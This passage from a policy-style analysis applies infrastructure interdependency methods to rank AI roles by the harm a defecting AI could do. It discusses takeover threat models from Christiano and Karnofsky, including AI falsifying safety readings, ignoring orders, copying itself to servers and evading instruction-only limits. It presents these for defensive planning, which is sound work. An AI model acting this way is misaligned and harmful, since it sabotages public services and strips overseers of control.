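# Using critical infrastructure interdependency analysis to rank where AI defection would do most harm

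## The question and the ideas it borrows

Critical infrastructure interdependency analysis is a set of methods for working out which services a society cannot do without, and how the failure of one service spreads to others. It usually covers electricity, water, telecommunications, transport and banking. Governments and utilities use the results to prepare for storms, equipment faults and attacks, and to decide what to repair first.

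The same methods might help with a newer problem. Companies, public agencies and armed forces now hand some of their work to AI systems. If many of those systems turned against people at around the same time, a great many of the jobs they hold would hardly matter, and it would be worth knowing beforehand which few would matter enormously.

A *role* is a job that people have given to an AI system, with the access and authority that come with it. *Defection* is an AI system deliberately acting against the people it works for, which includes doing its job badly on purpose. *Leverage* is how much an AI system could change outcomes for people by defecting in a given role, whether by disrupting a service or by taking control of one. Leverage doesn't depend on how likely defection is, so a role can have very high leverage even if the system in it will almost certainly never defect.

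### Why AI systems might turn on people together

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described one version of the worry in 2019. Developers create AI systems by searching through a huge number of possible policies (ways of behaving) and keeping those that score well in training. A policy aimed at gaining influence would also score well, because doing the task well is a good way to gain influence. Training could therefore produce influence-seeking systems that nobody intended, though Christiano did not claim to know how often. For a while such systems would be useful and look harmless, though there might be occasional scandals, such as an automated company taking money and disappearing. Meanwhile people would keep handing over work to AI, until society could no longer recover from a "correlated automation failure", in which many automated systems go wrong together. After that point,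 an influence-seeking system would stand to gain more from the aftermath of a catastrophe than from continuing to cooperate.

Christiano expected the failure to come during a crisis such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. In his scenario, a few systems misbehave in response to a local shock, which makes the shock larger and pushes more systems into conditions their training never covered. In a quieter version, military leaders issue an order and find that the automated forces ignore it.

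One objection is that the most influential systems would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, and so might police each other. Society probably could not recover if every world leader launched a coup on the same day either, but that does not make simultaneous coups likely. However, many military commanders in early twentieth-century China became warlords at about the same time without any strong agreement, because similar circumstances gave them similar opportunities. Similar opportunities may also be enough to produce a correlated failure among AI systems.

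Holden Karnofsky reached a related conclusion by another route in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog, Cold Takes. Karnofsky set aside why AI systems would attack and asked only whether they could win. He argued that roughly human abilities would be enough because there could be so many copies, whereas earlier writers had often imagined an AI vastly more intelligent than any human. Suppose it takes 10^30 computing operations to train the first human-level system and 10^14 operations per second to run one copy. The computation used for training could then run one copy for 10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, which is about 300 million years, or 300 million copies for a year each. That many copies would be more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces. The inputs are rough, and Karnofsky adapted them from a forecasting report, with human-level AI arriving around 2036.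 But even if the estimate were ten times too high, there would still be tens of millions of copies.

These arguments depend on different assumptions about the roles AI holds. Christiano's depends on AI being nearly everywhere. People cannot recover from the failure he describes because they have come to rely on automated systems in business, policing, administration and the military, and can no longer manage without them. Christiano grants that this fits less well if AI improves very fast, since there would be less time for broad deployment. Karnofsky also expects wide deployment, with AI helping to run companies and operating cars, robots and military drones, but does not think the danger depends on it. In the Cold Takes scenario, the attackers mainly need a place to run their servers safe from shutdown. They could get one by recruiting human allies or by pretending to do ordinary work on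 a company's machines. Even if people kept human-level AI scarce, a single system that broke into enough servers could copy itself and grow from there.

A ranking of roles is much more useful if Christiano is right, because then most of the danger comes from the roles AI systems hold, and finding the most dangerous ones is most of the work. If a system could start with almost no authority and still win, the ranking would give little warning, except perhaps about roles that involve guarding computing power and money.

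Neither argument includes any measurement of what depends on what. One critic fairly complained that Christiano's story leaves open whether AI would have to control militaries for the failure to be irrecoverable, or whether controlling basic infrastructure would be enough. Infrastructure analysts have at least spent decades studying what happens when basic services fail.

### The vocabulary of infrastructure studies

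Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001). Lewis and Petit, of Argonne National Laboratory, write in *Critical Infrastructure Interdependency Analysis* that the 2001 paper's scheme remains the most widely used in homeland security.

A *dependency* is a one-way link in which one service needs another to work, and an *interdependency* is a two-way link in which each needs the other. A pumping station that runs on grid power has a dependency on the grid. If the power plant also takes its cooling water from that pumping station, the two are interdependent. Lewis and Petit point out that an interdependency is two dependencies, so an analyst has to study each direction separately.

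The 2001 article sorts these links into four kinds, with examples that Penn State World Campus reprints for students. A *physical* link carries goods. A coal-fired power plant needs the railroad to bring coal, and the railroad needs the plant's electricity. A *cyber* link carries information, as when a grid operator relies on a computerized control system to watch and switch the lines. A *geographic* link exists when two systems are close together. If a power line and a fiber-optic cable hang under the same bridge, damage to the bridge can cut both, even though neither needs the other. *Logical* links are all the others, mostly ones that come from human decisions. For example, when gasoline gets cheap, more vacationers drive and the highways become congested.

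An AI system that operates equipment is part of a cyber link. One that picks suppliers, plans maintenance or sets budgets is part of a logical link, which the field analyzes poorly. Petit and Lewis, in *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses*, wrote that analysts treat logical dependencies as a catch-all for "human factors" and rarely include them in assessments. This omission can be serious. In *Critical Infrastructure Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies*, Petit and Lewis (2015) describe how the government ordered a shutdown at Canada's Chalk River Laboratories in 2009 over heavy-water leaks. Chalk River made a third of the world's medical radioisotopes, and only one of the four other reactors that made them was producing at the time, so the world ran short. A map of pipes and cables would not have shown how much depended on that one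 regulatory decision.

Rinaldi and colleagues also distinguished three kinds of failure that affect several services. In a *cascade*, a failure in one place causes failures elsewhere through dependencies. (CIPedia's *Cascading Failure* notes that power engineers use the word more narrowly, for the uncontrolled loss of one grid element after another.) In an *escalating* failure, one disruption makes a separate disruption worse or slower to repair, as when a telephone outage delays the crew repairing a burst water main. In a *common-mode failure*, which the 2001 article calls a common-cause failure, several things fail together because they share a cause, such as a hurricane that blocks roads and brings down power and telephone lines.

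Christiano's story includes both a common-mode failure and a cascade. Many systems acquire the same reason to defect at about the same time, and each one that misbehaves adds to the shock that sets off others. It would help to know which does more damage. Stergiopoulos, Kotzanikolaou and colleagues (2016), in *Time-based critical infrastructure dependency analysis for large-scale and cross-sectoral failures*, cite statistics on past incidents in which cascades between infrastructures were more common than expected but rarely extended four or five links. Those statistics come from media reports, and journalists probably miss small and distant effects, so the true reach may be longer. Still, if cascades usually die out early, a disaster on the scale Christiano and Karnofsky have in mind would need many starting points, and the main thing to look for would be what those starting points have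 in common.

### One satellite and 45 million pagers

The 1998 failure of the communications satellite Galaxy 4 illustrates most of these ideas, and is one of the cases that Rinaldi and colleagues used to introduce the subject. On May 19 the satellite could no longer stay pointed at the Earth. According to the Los Angeles Times' *When the Messages Stop*, this knocked out an estimated 90% of the 49.5 million pagers in the United States, along with card payments at gas stations and supermarkets, National Public Radio's feed and many private corporate networks. *Interdependencies in Civil Infrastructure Systems* (Heller, 2002) also lists missed market trades and patients who could not reach their doctors.

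Traced from the satellite, this was a cascade along cyber links. Users experienced it as a common-mode failure, because the pager and the gas pump's card reader stopped at the same moment even though neither depended on the other.

Paging companies came to depend on one satellite, Galaxy 4, because they liked its power and its position over Kansas, which gave them coverage of most of the country. Many of them also went without backup capacity, because it was expensive and satellites rarely failed. The president of the satellite's operator told the Los Angeles Times that when things never happen, "redundancy and backup capacity is not the first and foremost ..." Each company's choice was reasonable on its own. An analyst who interviewed them one at a time might have found nothing alarming, since the concentration is visible only when all the answers are compared.

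Customers with an alternative did better. The television network Telemundo moved to other satellites without interrupting its broadcasts. The paging company SkyTel kept spare capacity on another satellite, and The RF Page's *RF Current* (1998) reported that its one-way pagers switched over automatically. PageNet, the largest paging company, recovered more slowly because the industry had to re-aim tens of thousands of ground stations individually. It had restored service to a little over 40% of its customers by the next afternoon and hoped to reach 90% by the end of the week. The Los Angeles Times' *Satellite Problem Cuts Service to 90% of Pagers* reported that one cardiologist's fallback was to spend the night at the hospital.

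The satellite carried a spare for the processor that kept it pointed at Earth, and the spare failed too. The operator, PanAmSat, eventually blamed two unrelated faults, but some space scientists suspect a series of solar storms in the preceding weeks, as Carlowicz (2002) recounts in *Storms from the Sun*. If they are right, one cause may have damaged both units. Nobody can retrieve the satellite to find out. Either way, a spare that shares the original's design and surroundings gives less protection than it seems to, and a second copy of the same AI model would be an extreme case of such a spare.

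### What a ranking is for

Precautions cost money and reduce the benefit of using AI, so nobody will apply them everywhere. Ranking roles by leverage is a way to decide where to apply them first. For a role near the top, people could limit the AI system's authority, for instance by requiring a person to approve its more consequential actions, and keep staff trained and equipped to do the job without it. They could also divide the work among AI systems from different suppliers, much as SkyTel divided its risk between satellites. Peerenboom (2010), in *The Complexity of Infrastructure Interdependencies*, recommends similar measures for ordinary infrastructure, including contingency plans, backup systems and security terms in contracts, on the grounds that "you are only as secure as your suppliers and distributors".

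Such a ranking is only part of a risk assessment. Risk analysts usually combine the threat, the vulnerability to it and the consequences, and leverage is about consequences. Leaving out the probability of defection may cost less than one would expect. That probability is very hard to estimate, and if one model fills a thousand roles, its tendency to defect might vary less between them than the damage it could do. (It might also vary a lot. On Christiano's account a system defects when it has enough to gain, which would make the high-leverage roles the likelier ones as well.)

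Producing the ranking takes several steps:

1. Choose the essential functions, meaning the services whose loss would seriously harm a country.
2. Record what authority AI systems hold in each function, and how long people could run it adequately without them.
3. Model how disruption in one function spreads to others.
4. Look for combinations of roles that would do more harm together than their separate scores suggest.
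5. Separate the roles where defection would stop a service from those where it would hand an AI system control.
6. Rank the roles, and check the ranking against evidence that did not go into making it.

The main reason to doubt this approach is that analysts built their tools for accidents and outside attacks, whereas defection comes from an AI system that people have entrusted with the work. Stergiopoulos and colleagues use "failure" broadly to cover accidents, natural disasters and deliberate cyberattacks. Heller describes the US government's early infrastructure protection programs as concentrating on keeping malicious intruders out of information systems.

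Some of the toolkit should still carry over. A water pump without electricity stops whatever the reason, so a dependency map that works for storms ought to work for sabotage. The assumptions used with the map are less reliable for AI defection. Storms strike whether or not a society is vulnerable, but Christiano's influence-seeking systems would be more likely to defect when it is. A plan may also rely on a backup run by another copy of the defecting system, or on status reports that the system writes.

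A service may also keep running while it is in the wrong hands. Petit and Lewis reproduce an example from Idaho National Laboratory in which losing a power grid's control system does not by itself shut down the grid. The operators only lose the ability to monitor and switch it remotely. An analyst who considered only what happens when an AI system in that role breaks would score the role as fairly harmless.

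The response to Galaxy 4 depended on cooperation that nobody had to think about, including accurate readings and machines that followed their instructions. PanAmSat could still read the satellite's telemetry and send it commands. Engineers at Hughes, which had built the satellite, studied the data for a fix, and PanAmSat steered another satellite toward the vacant position with emergency permission from the regulator.

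## Choosing the essential functions: what official lists rank and what they leave out

Any ranking of AI roles starts from a list of functions, so it leaves out roles in functions that aren't listed. Several governments publish such lists. They are a good starting point, but most of them name functions without ranking them. The United States also spent years trying to sort individual facilities by importance, but most of the intended users whom auditors interviewed did not use the result.

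### Sectors, lifelines and functions

US law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) traces this wording to a law, still in force, that Congress passed just after the September 11, 2001, attacks. Presidents have designated 16 *sectors* that meet the definition, each a group of industries with a lead federal agency. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit for Congress, lists them alphabetically from chemicals to water, with dams, emergency services and commercial facilities in between. Each sector is very large; financial services, for example, includes both the payment systems that every bank needs and local insurance offices.

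The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates this work within the Department of Homeland Security, identifies four *lifelines*: transportation, water, energy and communications. It chose them because losing any one would directly affect infrastructure in many other sectors. The sector scheme comes no closer to a ranking than this division between lifelines and other sectors.

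The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) uses a similar name for something else. Its eight *community lifelines* are the services that emergency managers try to stabilize first after a disaster, including shelter, medical care and the handling of hazardous materials. FEMA chose them for the first days of a response, so a service that people can do without for a few weeks has little place there. (Banking does appear, but only as a component of communications.)

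In 2019 CISA published a different kind of list, the 55 *National Critical Functions*. Each entry is an activity that has to keep going, such as "distribute electricity" or "provide medical care", whoever owns the equipment. CISA sorts them into four groups: connect (9), distribute (9), manage (24) and supply (13). A function often depends on several sectors. GAO cites a commission on biological threats which found that providing medical care requires the health sector and ten others.

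The list of functions also defines harm more broadly than the 2001 law, which mentions only incapacity and destruction. A function belongs on the list if its "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction" would be debilitating. The broader definition matters a lot for defection because an AI system that keeps the water flowing while falsifying the safety readings has corrupted a function without destroying anything.

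Other schemes select organizations. In 2024 President Biden directed CISA to identify *systemically important entities*, meaning organizations whose disruption or malfunction could cause cascading harm across the nation, but the directive did not specify a method. The European Union's Critical Entities Resilience Directive of 2022 covers eleven sectors and gave member states until July 2026 to identify the critical entities in each. It requires national authorities to consider how many people use the service, how far other sectors depend on it, how severe and long-lasting an incident's effects would be, and whether alternatives exist. Those criteria are a reasonable starting point for estimating leverage.

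A separate EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, lets financial supervisors designate technology suppliers as critical, based partly on how hard they would be to replace. The first list, in November 2025, had 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. The United Kingdom has its own list of critical national infrastructure sectors, and it gave data centers that status in September 2024.

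### What it takes to get on a list

Inclusion on one of these lists shows that a government thinks a service matters, and usually that an official is responsible for it, but gives little idea of how much it matters compared with the others. Two CISA advisers in one region told GAO that the 55 functions had no order of priority, which made everything equally critical. CISA has described nearly 40% of the functions as local, so losing one in one place would not necessarily affect a wider area.

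Membership also depends on politics and administrative convenience. Space is a sector in both the EU and UK schemes, but in 2024 the US president declined advocates' request to make it one. American satellites are presumably no less important than European ones. Official status can also benefit businesses. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some business leaders cited CISA's advisory guidance on essential workers as authority to stay open despite local closure orders, and labor groups contested some of those claims.

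The US lists are also unsettled. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security ended the legal arrangement under which companies and agencies had discussed infrastructure risks in confidence. An executive order that month moved responsibility toward the states and called for changes to several policies, including the National Critical Functions. The documents that would carry out the order were still not available when the Congressional Research Service reported in March 2026. GAO had asked CISA in 2022 to write down the goals of the functions framework, but as of July 2025 CISA had not done so, because it was still working out what the order required. An analyst who uses the 55 functions should probably save a dated copy.

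### Twenty years of trying to rank assets

Attempts to identify the few facilities that matter most go back at least to the Second World War, when Allied planners looked for the factories and other sites whose destruction would cripple the Axis economy. They had persistent trouble finding such sites, and bombing raids that hit their targets often did less strategic damage than expected because the rest of the economy adapted.

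The modern American effort to list critical assets began badly. In 2003 the National Asset Database held 160 key assets. The Department of Homeland Security then asked states and territories for nominations, and by 2006 the database held 77,069 assets, including petting zoos and water parks. States also counted assets differently. San Francisco's light rail system was entered as one asset, while New York City's subway stations were entered individually. The department's inspector general concluded that many entries had no obvious importance and that there was no assurance the database included the truly critical assets.

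Congress responded in 2007 by requiring a shorter, classified list of assets whose loss would be catastrophic for a region or the nation. The National Critical Infrastructure Prioritization Program compiles the list based on potential deaths, economic loss, the length of any mass evacuation, and damage to national security. An asset reaches Level 1 if the harm from its loss would meet minimum thresholds in at least two of these four categories. The thresholds are not public, but the department intends them to represent harm on the scale of Hurricane Katrina or the September 11 attacks. In May 2021 the list held 88 assets at Level 1 and 1,316 at Level 2, with no ranking within either level.

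GAO interviewed 12 of CISA's regional advisers and a range of federal, state and industry officials about the program. Nine of the 12 advisers questioned its relevance and usefulness, as did all ten of the outside stakeholders whose views GAO counted. Only four officials reported using the list in their work. The complaints are specific enough to learn from, although the sample was small and GAO did not present it as representative.

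An adviser who had two weeks to validate dozens of assets thought the task was impossible because every estimate of consequences was subjective and, in the adviser's words, "a total guess". CISA headquarters replied that regional staff only had to confirm that the assets were still operating under similar conditions, not check the estimates. That is reasonable if somebody else checks them, but some states had said they lacked the expertise to model the consequences of a failure.

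The list also left out dependencies. Water officials preparing for a hurricane in 2017 found that it could include a major hospital but omit the water system that served it, even though the hospital would have to evacuate without water. The officials generally disregarded the list.

For AI, the most relevant complaint was about shared weaknesses. CISA officials gave the example of a large transformer on the electricity grid. Losing one might fall well short of the thresholds, so it stays off the list. If many transformers have the same flaw, an attacker could disable them together, with regional or national consequences. Replace the transformers with copies of one AI model and this is the common-mode failure that makes defection worrying in the first place. (There is also a mathematical reason why the most damaging group need not consist of the highest-ranked items, which belongs with the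 search for combinations.)

Finally, FEMA counted listed assets when it estimated each state's risk for grants, so states had a reason to nominate borderline facilities. CISA's reviewers even found nominations for facilities that no longer operated. Between fiscal year 2018 and May 2021, states nominated 421 assets and the list grew by 38. The incentive may have been weaker than the states believed, since asset counts made up only about 10% of the formula for the main state program, and FEMA officials told GAO that the counts were not strongly correlated with a state's risk score. No more than 14 of the 56 states and territories submitted anything in any year from 2017 to 2021.

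CISA officials defended part of the program's record, saying it had given them a broad picture they had lacked and taught them a lot about what would happen if particular assets failed. When a hurricane approaches, staff still search the list for facilities in its path. But a senior official thought the program had stopped turning up anything new and that people's time would be better spent elsewhere. CISA felt unable to drop it because the law requires it.

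The agency later reviewed the thresholds and reported in March 2024 that they were appropriate. It also added cyberattacks to the scenarios that states can use in nominations, and GAO closed the recommendation. A cyber scenario should help with the complaint about outdated threats, but it would help less with the transformer problem if states still nominate assets one at a time.

### Where AI falls between the sectors

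A list sorted by industry has no obvious place for a supplier that serves all of them. Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, described data centers and space systems as evolving components of the communications and information technology sectors when he argued to a House subcommittee that CISA should give those sectors more help (Montgomery, 2026). Among the 55 functions, cloud computing and AI models fit best under "provide information technology products and services", which also covers office printers. The Atlantic Council (2023), a think tank, had complained that the government classified infrastructure too coarsely to judge cyber risk.

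The government has tried assessing AI one sector at a time. A 2023 executive order, since revoked, gave the lead agencies 90 days to report on AI risks in their sectors. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reviewed the resulting 17 assessments. All of them identified uses of AI, but none fully evaluated the level of risk, which would have required estimating both the probability of an event and the harm it would do. Only one gave any likelihoods. The division into sectors matters more for leverage than the missing probabilities. Each agency could truthfully report that its sector uses an AI model for some modest purpose without anyone noticing that the sectors all use the same model, much as no single paging company could see how many others relied on Galaxy 4.

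An incident in July 2025 gives some idea of such suppliers' reach. An attacker slipped malicious instructions into the official version of Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant that programmers install on their own machines and that had 964,000 installations. According to *The Invisible Backbone*, a 2026 policy paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, the instructions failed to run only because of a syntax error. An AI system with a role in writing or distributing that software would have had the same reach without breaking in.

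### Should AI be a sector of its own?

*The Invisible Backbone*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, also gives the fullest case for making AI the seventeenth sector. It applies four tests that CISA has proposed for new sectors: the candidate should be a coherent set of assets or systems with a common function, disrupting it should be debilitating, existing rules should be inadequate to manage its risks, and coordination with government should bring real benefits. The group argues that AI passes all four and emphasizes concentration most. A handful of companies build the foundation models (large general-purpose models that other products run on), so a flaw in one model can spread to everything built on it. Designation would bring a lead agency and security standards, and would let the government identify which AI companies are systemically important.

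The closest thing to an official case against making AI a separate sector comes from the 2024 decision on space and the bioeconomy. Senior officials said that space was already part of so many sectors that a separate one did not make sense, and that the bioeconomy's risks were not unique enough. The objection about space applies at least as well to AI, which is spreading into every sector. The group answers that other agencies already regulated space systems, whereas no authority governs AI risks on the necessary scale. It adds that AI has vulnerabilities of its own, such as theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and poisoning of training data.

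That answer seems fairly strong for the companies that build and host models. It is weaker for AI used in a hospital or a utility, where a regulator usually exists and knows the business. It is also unclear what designation would now achieve, since much of its value lay in partnerships between government and industry, and the department removed the legal basis for those in 2025.

Designating AI as a critical infrastructure sector would have a limited effect on how roles are ranked. The proposed sector consists of model developers, data centers, chip makers and the services that deliver AI to customers, so a model that schedules power plants for a utility would still belong to energy. The paper also focuses on protecting AI from foreign governments and criminals, and barely discusses AI systems that act against their own users. It does propose using designation to map the sector's assets,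 and a map of which services run on which models would help this kind of ranking more than the designation itself.

### MITRE's alternative

A 2023 proposal from MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, starts from functions instead. In *Principles for Reducing AI Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructure*, the analyst Chris Sledjeski argues that infrastructure and AI are both too vast to tackle without narrowing them early. He proposes starting with all critical infrastructure and finding the sectors that depend on AI, then the functions within those sectors that AI makes possible, and keeping the ones whose disruption could be debilitating. The last step is to identify the particular hardware and software that need protection.

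Sledjeski also advises defining an unacceptable level of harm before deciding whether to use AI in a function at all. Sledjeski concedes that any number is somewhat arbitrary and suggests reusing thresholds the government already has. The scenarios can be rough, because they only have to show whether a failure would cause harm of the same order of magnitude as the threshold. Sledjeski also recommends paying special attention to widely used foundation models, since a vulnerability in one could affect dozens of industries at once.

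After a 2013 executive order, the government listed organizations where a cyberattack could be catastrophic, and the proposal builds on that list. These organizations generally used computers for a vital function that they could not practically perform any other way. The same test works for AI, and it is a rough way to ask about *fallback time*, which is how long people need to run a function adequately without the AI system.

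MITRE's method needs changes before it suits defection. It treats AI as something that outsiders attack, and it assumes that AI in infrastructure is mostly a component of other equipment or an aid to human workers. The second assumption was reasonable in 2023 but is already dated. In 2026 the CIA's deputy director revealed that the agency had used AI to create its first autonomous intelligence report. The method also filters functions first by where AI is in use, which ties the list to this year's adoption, and a function with no AI today may have a good deal next year. It is safer to choose functions by the harm at stake and then see what AI does in them.

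### A rule for choosing

A rule that borrows from all of these schemes would include a function if stopping it, or running it against the public's interests, would cause more than a stated amount of harm within a stated time. Analysts would set both numbers before looking at any candidates. They would then take the candidates from the 55 functions, plus anything on the European lists that the 55 leave out. Any supplier that serves several functions would get its own entry, and analysts would add up the harm across all the functions it serves.

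Suppose an invented country of ten million people sets its threshold at one million people seriously affected within a week. Its analysts consider four candidates, with made-up estimates:

| Candidate | People affected if it stops | People affected if it runs wrongly | Include? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating drinking water | 6 million | 6 million | Yes |
| Certifying water quality | 100,000 | 2 million | Yes |
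| Billing water customers | Almost none | 200,000 | No |
| Hosting software for 12 other functions | 1.8 million | 1.8 million | Yes |

The first three would all fall under "supply water" on the American list. Treating them as one function would give an AI system that sends bills the same importance as one that controls disinfection. Certification qualifies only because of the third column. If the laboratory closes for a week, the treatment plants keep running much as before, but if it passes unsafe water as clean, two million people drink it. The hosting company qualifies only because the analysts added up its effects. Its failure would affect 150,000 people through each of the 12 functions, which is far below the threshold, but the total would be 1.8 million if each function serves different people.

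The same example suggests splitting a function when its parts would fall on opposite sides of the threshold, or when their harms differ by roughly a factor of ten. Further splits aren't useful if they would only add names. Three similar treatment plants can remain one entry, with a note of any supplier they share. In CISA's scheme, which divides each function into subfunctions, then systems, then assets, this usually means stopping at subfunctions. The 2006 database filled up with subway stations because it listed individual assets.

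The estimates will still be guesses, so it makes sense to record them only to about the nearest factor of ten, along with who made them and whether that person gains from the answer. Analysts should include borderline functions, because nobody will look again at one they left out. An included function that turns out not to matter will only take some of their time and get a low score later.

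## Recording where AI systems hold authority

Once analysts have listed the functions, they need an inventory of the roles AI systems hold in each one. A function such as "distribute electricity" involves hundreds of jobs, and AI systems could do any number of them. One system may answer calls about bills while another chooses which power lines to take out of service for repairs.

The federal assessments that GAO reviewed in 2024 identified uses of AI one sector at a time, which is too coarse to show where AI systems hold authority. If a power company uses AI to forecast demand, the system's influence depends on whether anyone checks the forecast before deciding which plants to run, and a list of uses would not include that.

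### Context, affordances and permissions

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, offer a framework that suits this task. It is meant to help policymakers reduce the risk of losing control of AI. Because researchers still disagree about which abilities make a system dangerous, and at what level, the framework covers three things that people outside the model can see and change, rather than what goes on inside it. This focus also suits leverage, which leaves out the probability of defection.

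An AI system's *deployment context* is where it works and what people use it for. A system that only transliterates old documents in a military archive and one that helps choose targets both work in a military setting, but only the targeting system has a high-stakes context. In such a context, a malfunction could do severe harm, and complexity or lack of time makes the malfunction more likely to spread before anyone can stop it.

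*Affordances* are the resources and opportunities an AI system has for affecting the world, such as internet access or the ability to run code. Some affordances lead to others. A system that can create cloud accounts and manage login credentials can give itself more computing power or wider access.

*Permissions* are the actions that people have authorized the system to take with its affordances. A system with access to a social media site might have permission to read posts but not to publish them. A permission can also be conditional, such as requiring a person to approve each use.

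Stix and colleagues consider an AI assistant that manages someone's email. In the initial plan, it has access to the internet and the user's calendar and files, and it can read, send and delete messages. Stix and colleagues remove internet access because the assistant can answer email without it, and deletion because archiving tidies an inbox just as well and the user can undo it. File access is a harder case, because an assistant that can attach any file can also leak any file. The user could restrict access to one folder, approve each message before it is sent, or attach files by hand.

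The same procedure would work for a control room, but it would probably remove less authority. A utility may have bought the system solely to operate equipment, whereas having an AI delete email is only a minor convenience.

For estimating leverage, a restriction on an AI system should count only if something outside the system enforces it, such as a separate controller that rejects forbidden commands. Suppose a maintenance system's instructions tell it never to restart a pump, but its account on the control network would let it. A record based on its instructions would show no authority over pumps, but if the system defected, it could ignore the instructions and restart them.

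Even enforced limits may not last. Stix and colleagues expect commercial and strategic pressure to widen what AI systems are allowed to do, and warn that more advanced systems might persuade people to grant them extra access or might get around restrictions in unforeseen ways. They recommend repeating the analysis at set intervals and whenever the risk changes, for instance when a more capable model replaces the old one.

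### An inventory with eight columns

The framework gives an organization questions to ask about one AI system. Comparing many roles requires short answers to a common set of questions about each role, and a table with eight columns would hold most of the information needed to rank them.

The function served and the reach (how many people the role directly affects) describe the deployment context. Affordances determine whether the system can act or only give advice, and how fast it can act. The approval column records the main condition on the system's permissions. The columns for fallback time, underlying model and supplier are additions to the framework. Model and supplier are separate because a utility can get the same model from two suppliers.

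Here are entries for two fictional roles in the invented country of ten million people. A real inventory would give each role its own row, but two roles are easier to compare in columns.

| | Grid adviser | Pump agent |
|---|---|---|
| Function served | Transmitting electricity | Distributing drinking water |
| Advice or action | Recommends which lines to switch | Changes pump and valve settings itself |
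| Approval needed | An operator must carry out every step | None within set limits |
| Speed | One recommendation every few minutes | One change every ten seconds |
| Reach | 4 million people | 300,000 people |
| Fallback time | 2 hours | 3 weeks |
| Underlying model | Model A | Model A |
| Supplier | A grid software company | A pump manufacturer |

The adviser reaches 13 times as many people as the pump agent, so it may have greater leverage if operators follow nearly all of its recommendations, even though the pump agent can act without approval. The table doesn't show how well operators check those recommendations. The harm the pump agent could do by defecting depends on how its limits are enforced. Settings in a separate controller that the agent cannot change would cap the harm, but the agent could ignore limits that are only written in its instructions.

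Analysts learn little from fallback time unless they compare it with how long people can cope without the service. Grid operators still do the switching themselves, so they could manage without the AI's advice after a couple of hours of reorganizing. The water company has reassigned the staff who used to set the pumps by hand and would need three weeks to train others. If its tanks hold two days of water, that leaves a gap of nearly three weeks, unless the pumps can safely stay on their last settings.

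Reach should include only the people the role affects directly, because estimating indirect effects requires a model of how disruption spreads. Marking missing values as "unknown" also helps, because a reasonable guess would look as reliable as an entry that somebody had checked.

An AI system with several roles may need a row for each. If the grid adviser also drafts incident reports, that role belongs in a separate row because it carries much less authority. Some important rows will concern organizations not usually thought of as infrastructure. For example, an AI system that writes software updates for the pump manufacturer could, without access to any pump, affect every water company that installs them.

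### What is known about AI in real operations

Much of the expert writing on AI in infrastructure by late 2026 describes a trend, which can make it hard to tell which roles AI systems already hold. In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment study published on December 3, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid, keeping transportation safe and protecting communications networks. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, which has left them struggling with cyberattacks ever since. They also expect AI to displace workers gradually, leaving fewer chances for people to step in or reverse course.

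The researchers spent a year on this work and know the field well, so their judgment deserves some weight. But "becoming essential" describes a trend, and the displacement of workers is a forecast, so an analyst can't use either to determine how many control rooms would struggle without AI today.

The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) claims that US government, defense and infrastructure systems are rapidly adopting AI that either works without human oversight or provides the main basis for federal decisions. Because the claim combines two kinds of AI and three areas of use, it could be true even if unsupervised AI were rare in, say, water treatment.

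CSET's *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, a 2024 workshop report from a Georgetown University research center, notes that infrastructure companies had for many years used AI to make predictions and spot anomalies in cyber defense and other business activities. It describes newer uses, such as customer chatbots and faster coding, as potential ones. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) lists monitoring, predictive maintenance (estimating when equipment will need repair) and decision support. Most of these uses sound advisory, although some cyber defenses act without human approval.

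Official guidance covers more ambitious uses but does not establish that operators have adopted them. In April 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that writes widely used technical guidance, announced a planned profile, or tailored guide, for trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. Its concept note, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), lists examples including agents that respond to cyberattacks autonomously, self-driving vehicles, and AI that predicts and maintains a system's stability. The note says only that infrastructure operators "may" use such systems. In it, NIST also requests information about "current and emerging use cases", so the agency was still collecting the facts that an inventory would need.

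In 2025, several governments published joint principles for AI in *operational technology*, the computers that monitor and run physical equipment. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) quotes passages from them about practical obstacles. AI may be too slow for equipment with strict timing requirements, and older machines often lack data in a standard format. These obstacles are a reason to expect AI to spread more slowly among industrial controllers than in offices, though they don't show how far it has spread in either.

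Infrastructure operators would know where AI systems hold authority. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 report from the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants from infrastructure sectors, government and cybersecurity. They discussed attackers' use of AI and how to keep services running. Roundtables are a good way to learn what worries people, but nobody could use them to estimate an AI adoption rate.

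A survey, however large, would help a ranking only if it asked what role each AI system plays. Any utility with a modern spam filter could truthfully answer yes to "Do you use AI?" Better questions would be which equipment an AI system can operate, what it can do without approval, and when staff last did the same work without it. For now, analysts will probably have to ask operators these questions directly.

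Whoever compiles the inventory should also ask about planned AI roles, and mark each role as current or expected. Leaving out expected roles would make the inventory more factual but less useful, because precautions take time. Pendleton and colleagues argue that protections will become much harder and costlier to add once AI is built into critical systems. If so, it is best to identify high-leverage roles before AI systems fill them.

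### Links that older maps leave out

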